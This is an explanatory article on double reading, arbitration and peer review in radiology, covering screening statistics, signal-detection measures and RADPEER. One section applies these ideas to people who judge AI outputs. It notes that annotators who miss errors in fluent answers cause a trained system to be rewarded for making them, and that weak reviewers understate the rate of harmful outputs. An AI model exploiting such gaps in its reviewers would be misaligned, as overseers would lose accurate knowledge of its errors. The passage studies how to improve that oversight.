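# Double reading and discrepancy review in radiology, and what they teach about auditing human verdicts on AI outputs

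## What are double reading and discrepancy review, and what could it mean that they work?

In double reading, two people interpret the same medical images, usually before anyone acts on the result. In discrepancy review, colleagues go back over finished reports, look for cases where a second opinion differs from the first, and grade or discuss what they find. Radiologists have relied on both for decades and still argue about them. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, remark that most radiologists are firmly for or against double reading, based on relatively little evidence. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "it works".

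### How people read a mammogram and a CT scan

A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breasts, normally of a woman who has noticed nothing wrong. It usually includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at a slant from the side. In England the reader may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer. The reader compares the images with any earlier mammograms and enters a verdict of either return to routine screening or recall for further tests. *Breast screening* (2024), the national guidance on image reading, sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year for each reader. In 2024/25 the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). A reader therefore sees roughly 110 other women for every one whose cancer the programme finds.

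Reading a CT scan is a different sort of task, because there can be hundreds of images and the question is often open-ended, such as whether anything in them matters. The radiologist answers in a written report. Brady (2016) insists in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that this report is an opinion, which the radiologist forms by weighing the images against such things as the patient's history and earlier scans. It can be wrong because the radiologist missed an abnormality (60–80% of errors, by Brady's figures) or noticed it but misjudged what it meant. In an experiment that Brady recounts, 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and in the last scan the researchers had faded in a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that twelve of those had looked straight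 at it.

A report is an opinion, so a second reader's disagreement does not prove it wrong. Brady uses "error" only when there was a correct answer that the reader should have reached, and prefers "discrepancy" for the many cases where two conscientious people disagree.

### Where the second reader came from

The idea of double reading came out of a dispute about X-ray film in the 1940s. Public health services were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, and some doctors doubted that miniature film could show early disease as well as the standard large sheet. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) analysed a trial that compared types of film. About 1,200 people in a Veterans' Administration institution each had a chest X-ray on each of four types of film. Five specialists met to agree on their terms, then read all the films independently.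 Two or three months after finishing, they read the large celluloid films a second time.

The readers differed far more than the films did. From the same 1,256 large films, one reader picked out fewer than 60 people with signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. Readers were also inconsistent with themselves. Reader N's first reading of the large films missed 22 percent of the cases he called positive on his second, so the 24 to 30 percent of his positive cases that he missed on the other three types of film is weak evidence against those films. When Yerushalmy instead counted a case as positive only if at least three of the five readers had called it positive on the large film, a majority of readers missed 10 percent of those cases on each of the other three film types.

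In the same issue of the journal, Weber (1947) concluded in *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* that the problem was film reading, and that until somebody solved it, two people should read every survey film independently. Weber, who headed the federal tuberculosis control division, also hoped for better teaching, and added that "awareness of error is the threshold to correction". That last remark is a much bolder claim than the advice about two readers. A second reader plainly gives the patient another chance at a correct reading, but the 1947 data had no bearing on whether radiologists who hear about their mistakes then make fewer of them.

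The disagreement has persisted despite better equipment. Brady cites a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

### What departments do now

Double reading is compulsory in English breast screening. The software lets a service blind the second reader by hiding the first verdict, but this is optional, and *Breast screening* notes that paperwork may still give the verdict away. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Without it, a service might recall every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, and the European guideline group ECIBC points out that this rule is bound to recall more healthy women.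 Outside screening, practice varies a good deal. Two radiologists may agree on a report together, or the second may simply check the first one's text. In a survey that Geijer and Geijer cite, Norwegian radiologists put the share of all examinations that get a double reading at 33%.

Discrepancy review has two main forms, scored peer review and peer learning. In scored peer review, a colleague grades an old report on a fixed scale. The best-known scheme is RADPEER, from the American College of Radiology (ACR). *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes it as part of ordinary work, in which a radiologist who compares a new scan with the patient's previous one also scores the previous report from 1 to 4 for agreement. Peer learning doesn't use scores. The ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* presents it as a group activity in which colleagues review one another's work, give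 feedback and commit to improving together.

An outcome audit compares a reader's past verdicts with what later proved true and reports the result as rates, without needing a second opinion. Biopsies supply some of the true answers, as do interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next round. A test set is a collection of cases with known answers that readers work through away from the clinic. Readers in England must take part in such a scheme every year and compare the results with their real-life figures. A seeded case is a case with a known answer that someone inserts, unannounced, into a person's ordinary work.

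| Practice | When it happens | Does the checker know the first verdict? | What decides who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Before anyone acts on the result | In some services | The two readers' agreement, or an arbitrator |
| Scored peer review | After the report, often when the patient returns | Yes | One colleague's opinion |
| Peer learning | After the report | Usually | Group discussion, with later findings where they exist |
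| Outcome audit | Yearly, on past verdicts | There is no second reading | Biopsies and later cancers |
| Test set | Outside ordinary work | There is no first verdict | Answers that the organisers already hold |

The last column matters most. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) accepts that the patient's final outcome is the definitive check on a report, but explains that departments seldom use it because it can take very long to learn and following up every patient would cost too much. They rely instead on agreement between radiologists, which is sometimes a poor substitute for the truth. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026), six examiners classified 149 salivary gland lesions that pathologists had already diagnosed, and all six agreed on the wrong answer for four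 of them.

Knowing the outcome also biases reviewers. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for reviewers who did. Reviewers who are told at the start of a meeting that the patient came back with a tumour will therefore find more mistakes than the original reader could fairly have avoided.

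### Correcting a case, measuring a reader, improving a reader

When a second reader spots a tumour that a colleague missed, the woman gets her biopsy, so double reading has corrected that case. The colleague doesn't benefit unless somebody mentions the miss, and even then may read next week's mammograms exactly as before. An annual audit measures the reader. It may show accurately that someone misses too many cancers, but it comes too late for most of the women concerned, and the reader can ignore the result. Improving a reader means that the same person, reading alone, gets more of the next cases right. Neither correcting cases nor measuring readers necessarily does this.

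Each of these aims needs its own evidence. To show that double reading corrects cases, a researcher has to compare final verdicts from single and double reading with what later proved true. A measurement of readers has to be repeatable, so two colleagues marking the same report should give it the same score, and readers who score badly one year should tend to score badly the next. Improvement is the hardest to show, because readers gain experience and hospitals buy new machines regardless of the review meetings. Showing it takes new cases, an independent way to establish the right answers, and preferably a comparison group that had no meetings. A falling discrepancy rate is not enough, because it could also mean that readers have picked up one another's habits or grown reluctant to mark each other down.

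Many schemes reasonably pursue several aims at once. English services use their reviews of interval cancers for monitoring, and *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* also calls them particularly valuable for educating readers. An arbitration panel settles cases and lets newer members hear how experienced ones think. But the aims can conflict. Brady quotes the view that peer review can be a coach or a judge but will fail if used as both. The practical reason, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (2020), is that radiologists report fewer errors when a score feeds into a personal error rate, which leaves less to learn from.

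### What the rates mean

When cancer is this rare, the percentage of correct verdicts is almost useless for measuring whether a reader has improved, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99% of the time. Yerushalmy's 1947 paper already used the two measures that avoid this problem. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the reader catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases that the reader passes.

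The table below shows results for one imaginary reader of 10,000 screening mammograms. The 90 cancers found match the English rate of 9.0 per 1,000, and the other counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 30 | 9,570 | 9,600 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Specificity is 9,570 out of 9,880, or 96.9%, so the false-positive rate is 3.1%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the reader calls back, 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* treats it as a sign of how well a service picks out the true cancers among those it refers for tests. Even with a specificity near 97%, more than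 three in four recalls in this example are false alarms, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

A service knows its recalls and their biopsy results within weeks, but it learns of the 30 missed cancers (bottom left) only as they surface over the following years, and some may not surface before the next round.

Adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one gives a single figure, called the net detection rate or Youden's index. The reader in the table scores 0.72, while someone who recalled women by tossing a coin would score zero.

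### More cautious, or better?

A reader can catch more cancers without getting better at recognising them. In one model, each mammogram arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reader recalls the woman whenever that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Cancers arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges overlap because some healthy breasts look alarming and some cancers barely show. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies this model to family doctors deciding whom to refer for possible cancer, and explains that a lower threshold catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms.

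Discrimination is how far apart the two kinds of case lie in the reader's mind. The usual model draws suspicion as two bell curves of equal width, one for cancers and one for healthy women, and measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This distance is d′ ("d-prime"), and Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, calculate it for mammogram readers as

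d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. For the reader in the table, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(3.1%) is −1.86, so d′ is about 2.5.

Suppose this reader attends a year of discrepancy meetings, then reads another 10,000 mammograms with the same mix of cases and catches 100 of the 120 cancers, ten more than before. Whether the meetings taught the reader anything depends on the number of false recalls. If false recalls have risen from 310 to about 577, the two z values are 0.97 and −1.57, and d′ is still 2.5, so the reader has only become more cautious. If false recalls have stayed at 310, d′ has risen to 2.8, and the reader has become better at telling cases apart. The net detection rate does not cleanly separate these possibilities because it rises in both,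 to 0.77 for the merely cautious reader and 0.80 for the improved one.

The people running a screening programme may still want more caution. People disagree about whether finding ten cancers justifies about 270 extra recalls. But a manager could get that result without meetings by asking readers to recall more women.

Raat and colleagues cite laboratory work in which radiologists reached a d′ of 1.9 on a set of mammograms when they could look freely, and about 1 after a quarter-second glimpse. Pillong and colleagues found that their six ultrasound examiners differed both in d′ and in where they set the threshold. An examiner with six years' experience had the highest d′, ahead of three colleagues with nineteen or more. With only six examiners, this is no more than a reason not to assume that practice alone produces a high d′.

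The English programme lets its readers make a rough version of the same distinction. Each year, they can look up a chart that plots their cancer detection against their recall, divided into quarters by the national averages. Being above or below average on both suggests a different threshold. Finding more cancers with fewer recalls suggests better discrimination, or luck. At the national rate, 1,000 readings include about nine cancers that screening will find, so two more or fewer would move a reader a long way up or down the chart. *Breast screening* therefore advises caution with totals below 1,000 readings.

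### People who judge AI outputs

These terms also apply to people who judge the work of AI systems. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Safety reviewers read conversations or logs of a system's actions and decide whether anything in them was harmful. Expert graders, such as physicians or mathematicians, mark answers that no program can mark. Code reviewers decide whether AI-written changes may go into a piece of software. Here, "reviewer" means any of these people, and a reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that they catch.

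Mistakes by people who judge AI outputs can have wider effects than a radiologist's. A wrong verdict on a mammogram harms one woman, whereas an annotator's verdicts become training data. Developers commonly train a second model to predict which answers annotators will prefer, then adjust the main system towards answers that this model scores highly. If annotators regularly miss mistakes in fluent answers, the main system is rewarded for making them. In evaluation, graders' errors directly affect the scores people use to compare systems. A developer who bases a release decision partly on a safety test also relies on the reviewers' sensitivity. If they catch half of the harmful outputs and raise no false alarms, the measured rate of harmful outputs will be half the true rate.

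Threshold and discrimination are just as easy to confuse when people review AI outputs. Reviewers who are told to be stricter will flag more harmful outputs, but also more harmless ones. A manager who counts only the harmful outputs caught will think the reviewers have become better at telling the two apart. The manager of a screening service can check readers' verdicts against biopsies and interval cancers, but there is often no comparable check for verdicts on AI outputs, and many reviewers never find out whether they were right.

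## Does a second reading make the verdict more accurate?

A second reading makes breast screening more accurate, as long as someone settles the disagreements. English services that use two readers and arbitration find more cancers and recall fewer women than the first reader alone would. Outside screening, a second reading usually finds more disease but also produces more false alarms, and researchers have often had no good way to tell which reader was right. The effect on accuracy depends a lot on the rule a department uses to combine verdicts and on how often both readers make the same mistake.

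### The arithmetic of combining verdicts

Suppose each reader catches 80% of cancers and passes 95% of healthy women, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reader's mistake on a mammogram doesn't make the other reader more likely to get it wrong. If the service recalls every woman whom either reader wants to recall, it misses a cancer only when both readers do. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 96%. But a healthy woman now avoids recall only if both readers pass her, so specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. If the service instead recalls only the women both readers want to recall, specificity rises to 99.75% but sensitivity falls to 64%.

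The table applies these rules to the earlier imaginary population of 10,000 women, 120 of whom have cancer.

| Rule for recall | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 95% | 96 | 494 |
| Either of two readers | 96% | 90.25% | 115 | 963 |
| Both of two readers | 64% | 99.75% | 77 | 25 |
| Majority of three readers | 89.6% | 99.3% | 108 | 72 |

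A majority vote of three readers does better than a single reader on both measures. It needs a third reading only when the first two readers disagree about a mammogram, which makes it the simplest form of arbitration.

These gains depend heavily on the readers' misses being independent. Some cancers are too small or too well hidden for anyone to see. If 10% of cancers are invisible to every reader and each reader still catches 80% overall, each catches eight in nine of the visible cancers, and both miss only one visible cancer in 81. Recalling patients flagged by either reader then finds 0.9 × 80/81 = 88.9% of all cancers rather than 96%, and adding more readers could not raise this above 90%.

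A single reader could do nearly as well as two by recalling more women. In the bell-curve model, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a d′ of about 2.5. If that reader lowered the threshold for recall until specificity fell to 90.25%, sensitivity would rise to about 88%. In this example, the second reader doubles the labour but adds less than one percentage point of sensitivity beyond what the single reader could reach at the lower threshold. If the two readers' mistakes were fully independent, the second reader would add nearly eight points.

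### What happens in English breast screening

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of routine records on 805,206 women from 33 English centres, all of which used two readers and arbitration. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Also recalling everyone whom only the second reader picked out would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, lower than the first readers' own rate. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. These counts imply that about 17% of the first readers' recalls would have found a cancer, compared with 21% of the recalls the centres actually made.

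*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* gives recall rates for 401,682 women at 22 English centres over much the same period, so it may include many of the same women. Arbitration reduced the recall rate from the first reader's 9.57% to 7.52% at first screens, and from 3.90% to 3.01% at later screens.

The figure of 627 slightly overstates the gain from double reading. It compares double reading with a hypothetical service that acts on every recall by a first reader, but the 7,055 cancers exclude any that a first reader correctly flagged and an arbitrator dismissed. This loss was small in a Dutch study of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, where a second reading with discussion of disagreements added 37 cancers and dropped one that the first reader had flagged.

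Some of the benefit may also come from who reads second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,119,191 screens from the same English trial, which was designed to study fatigue. Second readers did slightly better than first readers, possibly because senior staff more often read second. In the Dutch study, two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 additional cancers.

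The cancers that only the second reader caught were less advanced. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm, and had reached fewer lymph nodes. Catching cancer at this stage may be what screening is for, or it may be overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. The verdict "cancer" is correct in both cases, so greater accuracy doesn't show whether the second reading helped her.

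### How often readers share a mistake

If two readers each had 80% sensitivity and made independent mistakes, 16.7% of the cancers the pair found would be ones that only the second reader caught. If one cancer in ten were invisible to every reader, that share would drop to 10% at the same sensitivity. The English share of 8.9% is much closer to 10%. The comparison is rough because arbitrators discard some of the second reader's findings and real readers don't all have 80% sensitivity.

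The counts from Cooper and colleagues allow a better check because they include interval cancers for three years after each screen. In the 382,490 screens with a blinded second reader, the services found 3,355 cancers and another 768 were diagnosed later. First readers had flagged 74% of that total and second readers 78%. If their misses had been independent, the two readers together would have flagged 94%, but the services found 81%. Arbitrators may account for some of the gap, and some of the later cancers were probably impossible to see at the time, so a second reader couldn't have caught them.

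False alarms overlap even more. Roughly 9,000 women in whom screening found no cancer were flagged by both readers, compared with about 640 expected if the readers' decisions had been independent at the same recall rates. Arbitrators reviewed few of these cases because most centres sent them only the disagreements.

Calling double reading "independent" can be misleading, because blinding stops one reader from copying another but both may still misread the same shadow. In *Screening outcome for interpretation by the first and second reader*, Hovda, Sagstad and colleagues call double reading in Norway's breast programme independent for practical purposes, because first and second readers there differ only negligibly in how many women they recall and how many cancers they find. Two readers with identical rates may still be missing the same tumours.

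Even with so much overlap, double reading in England makes verdicts more accurate. In the blinded screens, first readers alone flagged 74% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 4.3% of the other women. After the second reading and arbitration, the services found 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 3.1% of the other women. This raised d′, a measure of how well verdicts separate cancers from other cases, from about 2.4 to about 2.8. Lowering the threshold alone would have increased false alarms as well as detections.

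### Recall everyone, or arbitrate?

Dutch researchers have tested the simpler rule of recalling every woman whom either reader picks out. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers. About 13% of these extra recalls led to a cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls, so each additional cancer came with between six and seven false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the English centres avoided the extra false alarms.

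Arbitration can also introduce errors. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which a third reader reviewed each disagreement and decided whether to recall the woman. For blinded double reading, arbitration would have reduced recalls from 3.3% to 2.2% of women. It would also have reduced sensitivity from 83% to 76%, because the third readers dismissed real cancers along with the false alarms. They were working retrospectively, and might have been more careful with a patient waiting. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that the arbitrator's verdict is correct.

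### Hiding the first verdict

A reader who knows what a colleague decided may drift towards the same answer. Smith called this "alliterative error" in a 1967 monograph on mistakes in radiology. Cooper and colleagues could look for it because 34.2% of the women in their data had a blinded second reader and the rest did not. Second readers seem to have been influenced by a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision against recall. At a woman's first screen, when the first reader had chosen recall, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they were blinded. When the first reader had decided against recall, second readers chose it in 2.32% of cases without blinding and 2.33% with it.

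In a service with arbitration, copying a recall matters because women whose two readers agree on recall normally go straight for tests, without the arbitrator reviewing the case. After arbitration, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader was not blinded and 3.96% when the second reader was blinded. Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.6% and 82.4%. Blinding may therefore have spared about two healthy women in every thousand a recall, with no visible drop in cancers detected.

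Most centres in this comparison used only one method, so differences between centres could account for some of the result. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, which copying can't explain because first readers had no earlier verdict to copy. Six centres used both methods and showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that differences between centres account for the whole result.

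A Dutch programme ran a fairer test by alternating blinded and non-blinded reading from month to month. It recalled every woman either reader flagged. Cooper and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without. With blinding, interval cancers were lower, at 1.5 per 1,000 screens compared with 2.1, and recalls were higher, at 3.3% compared with 2.9%. The number of cancers found at screening did not differ significantly, so the case for higher sensitivity depends partly on the interval cancers.

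Both sets of results favour blinding, but it was associated with fewer false alarms in England and fewer missed cancers in the Netherlands. The recall rules explain part of this difference. Where one reader's decision is enough to recall a woman, a second reader who copies that decision does not affect whether she is recalled. Blinding can then raise recalls only if unblinded second readers are reluctant to overrule a colleague who saw nothing wrong, or if first readers change their behaviour. English second readers showed no such reluctance, and the two studies are hard to reconcile on this point.

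### Outside screening

Geijer and Geijer excluded screening and mammography from their review because screening readers concentrate on finding disease, whereas hospital radiologists must also weigh false alarms. They also excluded the checking of trainees' reports. The 46 studies they found varied too much in methods and definitions to combine into one estimate, and they did not grade the studies for quality.

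Rates of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from emergency head CT scans reread by neuroradiologists, who found 4 significant errors in 1,081 cases. The highest came from children referred to a specialist centre by other hospitals. A centre that receives complicated patients will find more discrepancies, so the range reflects the choice of cases as well as the skill of the readers. Many discrepancies made little difference to patients' care. In one set of trauma scans, the second reader disagreed with 30% of reports, but doctors changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases.

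In many of these studies, especially those in which a sub-specialist reread a generalist's report, the second reader's opinion was treated as correct, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error. Two studies compared both opinions with a final diagnosis where one existed, and the specialist's was more accurate in 84% of neuroradiology cases and 90% of children's cases. The specialists were therefore probably right more often than not, though patients whose diagnosis becomes clear may not be typical. Second readers also miss things. In a study of 177 trauma patients, rereading found missed injuries in 85, but the second reader overlooked injuries in 14.

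A majority vote among several radiologists is more consistent than one radiologist's verdict, but it can still be wrong. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured agreement about chest X-rays on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs), agreement was 0.44 between two individual radiologists and 0.62 between two panels of three that each decided by majority. When the panels instead counted the finding as present if any member had seen it, agreement was 0.43, no better than between individuals.

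Some of the studies in the review measured both sensitivity and specificity, for one reader and for two. The table lists six of them, with d′ calculated from their figures.

| Examination | One reader: sensitivity / specificity | Two readers: sensitivity / specificity | d′, one reader → two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barium enema, 60 cases | 68% / 96% | 82% / 91% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Barium enema, 994 cases | 76% / 91% | 76% / 86% | 2.0 → 1.8 |
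| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | 33% / 92% | 46% / 87% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Breast MRI | 80% / 88% | 91% / 81% | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Small bowel X-ray, 55 cases | 66% / 82% | 68% / 91% | 1.3 → 1.8 |
| Small bowel X-ray, 120 cases | 65% / 90% | 81% / 94% | 1.7 → 2.4 |

In the top four rows, specificity falls and d′ hardly rises or even drops, so the pair behaved much like one reader with a lower threshold. The two small bowel studies are the exceptions. In both, a pair of gastrointestinal radiologists reread the original clinical report, so the gain may come from expertise rather than having two opinions. Both studies are also small, and Geijer and Geijer found it unclear how the researchers had carried out the larger one.

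### Why another review was more favourable

Pow, Mello-Thoms and Brennan (2016), in *Evaluation of the effect of double reporting on test accuracy*, reached a more favorable conclusion two years earlier. According to HealthDay's *Double reporting valid for reducing error in diagnosis* (2016), they consider double reading a validated way to reduce error and recommend that readers work independently, with arbitration or a consensus discussion when they disagree. They agree with Geijer and Geijer that double reading generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

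The reviews differ mainly because they cover different work. Of the 41 studies in Pow and colleagues' review, 23 were about mammography, which Geijer and Geijer excluded. Mammography has long follow-up, a yes-or-no verdict and, in many programmes, an organised way to settle disputes. It's the best-studied setting for double reading and probably the most favourable. Pow and colleagues describe the studies of neuroradiology, chest and gastrointestinal imaging as small and their results as promising.

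They also weigh the same facts differently. Health Imaging's *Double reporting works well, may cost less than other corrective strategies* describes one of their examples, an experiment with 100 chest X-rays, 35 of which showed subtle lung cancers that doctors had initially missed. The averages for single readers match the chest X-ray row in the table above, so this is evidently the same experiment. Pow and colleagues use it to argue that double reading helps where missing a lesion is especially dangerous. Geijer and Geijer report its conclusion that double reading had little overall impact on finding lung cancer. Both interpretations are fair, because two readers found more of the cancers but still missed over half and raised more false alarms.

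An older experiment provides better evidence for a third opinion. In 1978 Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently, then combined their answers in various ways. Geijer and Geijer report that the most effective method was to settle disagreements between two readers with the independent interpretation of a third, who did not know what the dispute was about. Errors fell by 37% and correct interpretations rose by 18%, while the cost of each error-free interpretation rose by 19%. If every interpretation was either right or wrong, those percentages imply that the error rate fell from about a third to about a fifth. That is a large improvement, but it came from recombining readings in an experiment, not from clinical practice.

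A second reading can help even when the same person does it. In *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality*, Swensson, Gur and colleagues (1999) asked six radiologists to each rate 529 chest cases six times. Averaging each radiologist's six ratings improved accuracy by 30%, on a measure of how well the ratings separate abnormal films from normal ones. Some of a reader's mistakes must therefore be temporary lapses, which another reading can correct whoever does it. Repeated readings by the same reader would not correct a fixed misunderstanding of what a tumour looks like.

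### What the extra reading costs

In the English data, the second readers made 805,206 readings and caught 627 cancers that the first readers had missed, or one for roughly every 1,280 readings. Arbitrators then had to settle the disagreements. But the centres recalled about 5,400 fewer women than the first readers wanted to, which avoided nearly nine clinic visits for each extra cancer caught.

Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that radiologists in Norwegian hospitals spend 20 to 25% of their working hours double-reading a third of examinations. Those hours could go to patients who are waiting for a first reading. Pow and colleagues argue that alternatives such as training and standard report templates can also be expensive and often do little for experienced readers. That's a reason to compare double reading with the alternatives, but it doesn't show that double reading is worth a fifth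 of a department's time.

Geijer and Geijer would rather reserve double reading for high-risk examinations. They also suggest that sending scans straight to the right sub-specialist may be more efficient. The time a second reading takes is also part of why giving it to a machine is attractive.

### Does the first reader hear about the change?

Norwegian radiologists can choose to ask a colleague for a second reading while the case is still current. Lauritzen, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT*, compared the preliminary and final reports for 1,071 double-read abdominal CT scans of surgical patients at five hospitals. Experienced surgeons judged that 146 reports (14%) had changed in a clinically important way. Three changes required immediate action, 35 implied a different treatment and 108 required further investigation. In one of the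 three urgent cases, the preliminary report described normal findings after an operation, and the final report identified a leak from a surgical join in the bowel.

Lauritzen's group found fewer important changes in 1,023 chest CT scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Norwegians put spotlight on double reading* gives the figure as 91 reports, or 9%, with lung specialists judging which changes were important. In both studies, about four in five of the important changes made the findings more serious.

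These are not error rates for Norwegian radiology, because the first readers chose which scans to send on and probably chose the harder ones. Some second readers may also have had later information about the patient. The surgeons and lung specialists rated how much each change mattered, but the researchers did not establish how the changes affected patients. Lauritzen put most of the intermediate changes to abdominal reports down to differences in judgement rather than clear mistakes. He told AuntMinnieEurope that follow-up decisions based on radiology reports might be "more random than we would like to believe" (*Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?*, 2016).

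Still, someone had noticed an important difference in 237 reports across the two studies, usually in time to act on it. Each was a chance to teach the first reader something. Lauritzen said that Norwegian departments did not discuss such discrepancies systematically, and that fewer than 10% kept a record of them. A correction could therefore reach the patient's doctor without the first reader hearing about it. "Hence, we are likely to make the same mistakes over," he said. He wanted to add regular discrepancy meetings to Norwegian double reading and find out whether they would reduce errors.

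## How well does retrospective peer review record errors?

American radiologists keep the kind of record that Lauritzen found missing in most Norwegian departments. By the time of a 2018 survey, they had entered more than 41 million reviews in RADPEER, the ACR's scheme for grading old reports. This record is a poor guide even to how often radiologists make mistakes, because departments record very different error rates depending on how they run the reviews, radiologists hold back criticism of their colleagues, and specialists often grade the same mistake differently.

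### How RADPEER works

Under RADPEER, radiologists grade the report on a patient's previous scan while reading the new one. The ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* lists three grades, and reviewers can add a letter to grade 2 or 3 to record whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. The examples in the table come from the ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
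|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter | A 7 mm lymph node on an abdominal CT scan |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | A finding radiologists should catch most of the time, unlikely to matter | A 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI scan |
| 3b | A finding radiologists should catch most of the time, likely to matter | A 1.5 cm adrenal mass in a patient with a lung mass |

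False alarms count as errors, just as misses do. If a radiologist mistakes a newborn's skin fold for a collapsed lung and the baby gets a chest tube, that is a 3b. The *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017) describes the ACR's 2016 revision of the scale. Several of the studies below used an older four-grade version, in which a 3 meant a diagnosis that a radiologist should usually make and a 4 meant one they should almost always make.

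The department's chair or a quality committee reviews any case graded 2b or above and can change the grade before it is recorded. The department then sends its grades to the ACR, which knows the doctors only by number. The department can produce reports for each radiologist, each site or the whole group, and compare its scores with those of all participants. The ACR sets no minimum number of reviews and no benchmark for an acceptable score.

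None of these steps requires anyone to check the grade against the patient's final diagnosis. Some radiologists choose which old reports they grade, while others use software that picks them at random, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

### Why radiologists hold back

*Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* (Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 survey that more than 300 practices answered; the percentages here come from Radiology Business. About 31% of respondents said that significant discrepancies went unreported at their practice, and 44% said this did not happen. Respondents often blamed under-reporting on fear of offending colleagues or getting someone punished. About 35% felt awkward evaluating senior colleagues, and 56% worried that lawyers could obtain the reviews in a malpractice case.

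These answers show that many radiologists distrust the record, but not how many errors are missing from it. Reviewers' written comments offer more direct evidence. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, Margaret O'Keeffe and colleagues, who ran a pilot scheme in Canada, cite a study of such comments. It found that some reviewers had given a report a 1, for full agreement, and then written a minor criticism that should have earned it a 2.

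Peer review also produces far more agreement than other ways of checking reports. Radiologists who grade one another typically agree 97 to 99% of the time. When William Masch and colleagues in Michigan compared radiology reports with the opinions of other specialists, a third of the reports were discordant, according to Radiology Business' *Why non-radiologists should lead radiology QA efforts*. The other specialists could have been wrong in some of those cases, but radiologists themselves had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports in a blind rereading at Massachusetts General Hospital.

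Politeness may explain only part of the gap. O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that research studies tend to include more abnormal scans than ordinary work does, and most disagreements are about abnormalities that the first reader missed. Researchers also record a wider range of findings than a radiologist would put in a routine report.

### The same work, different error rates

The clearest evidence that the review method affects the recorded discrepancy rate comes from one American academic institution. Its radiologists had been entering their reviews on the RADPEER website. Three sections, with 24 radiologists, then switched to a tool inside their image-viewing software, which prompted them to review old reports at random without showing who had written them. Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019), in *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, compared the four months before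 the switch with the four months after and found that the average rate of significant discrepancies (2b or above) rose from 0.19% to 0.93%.

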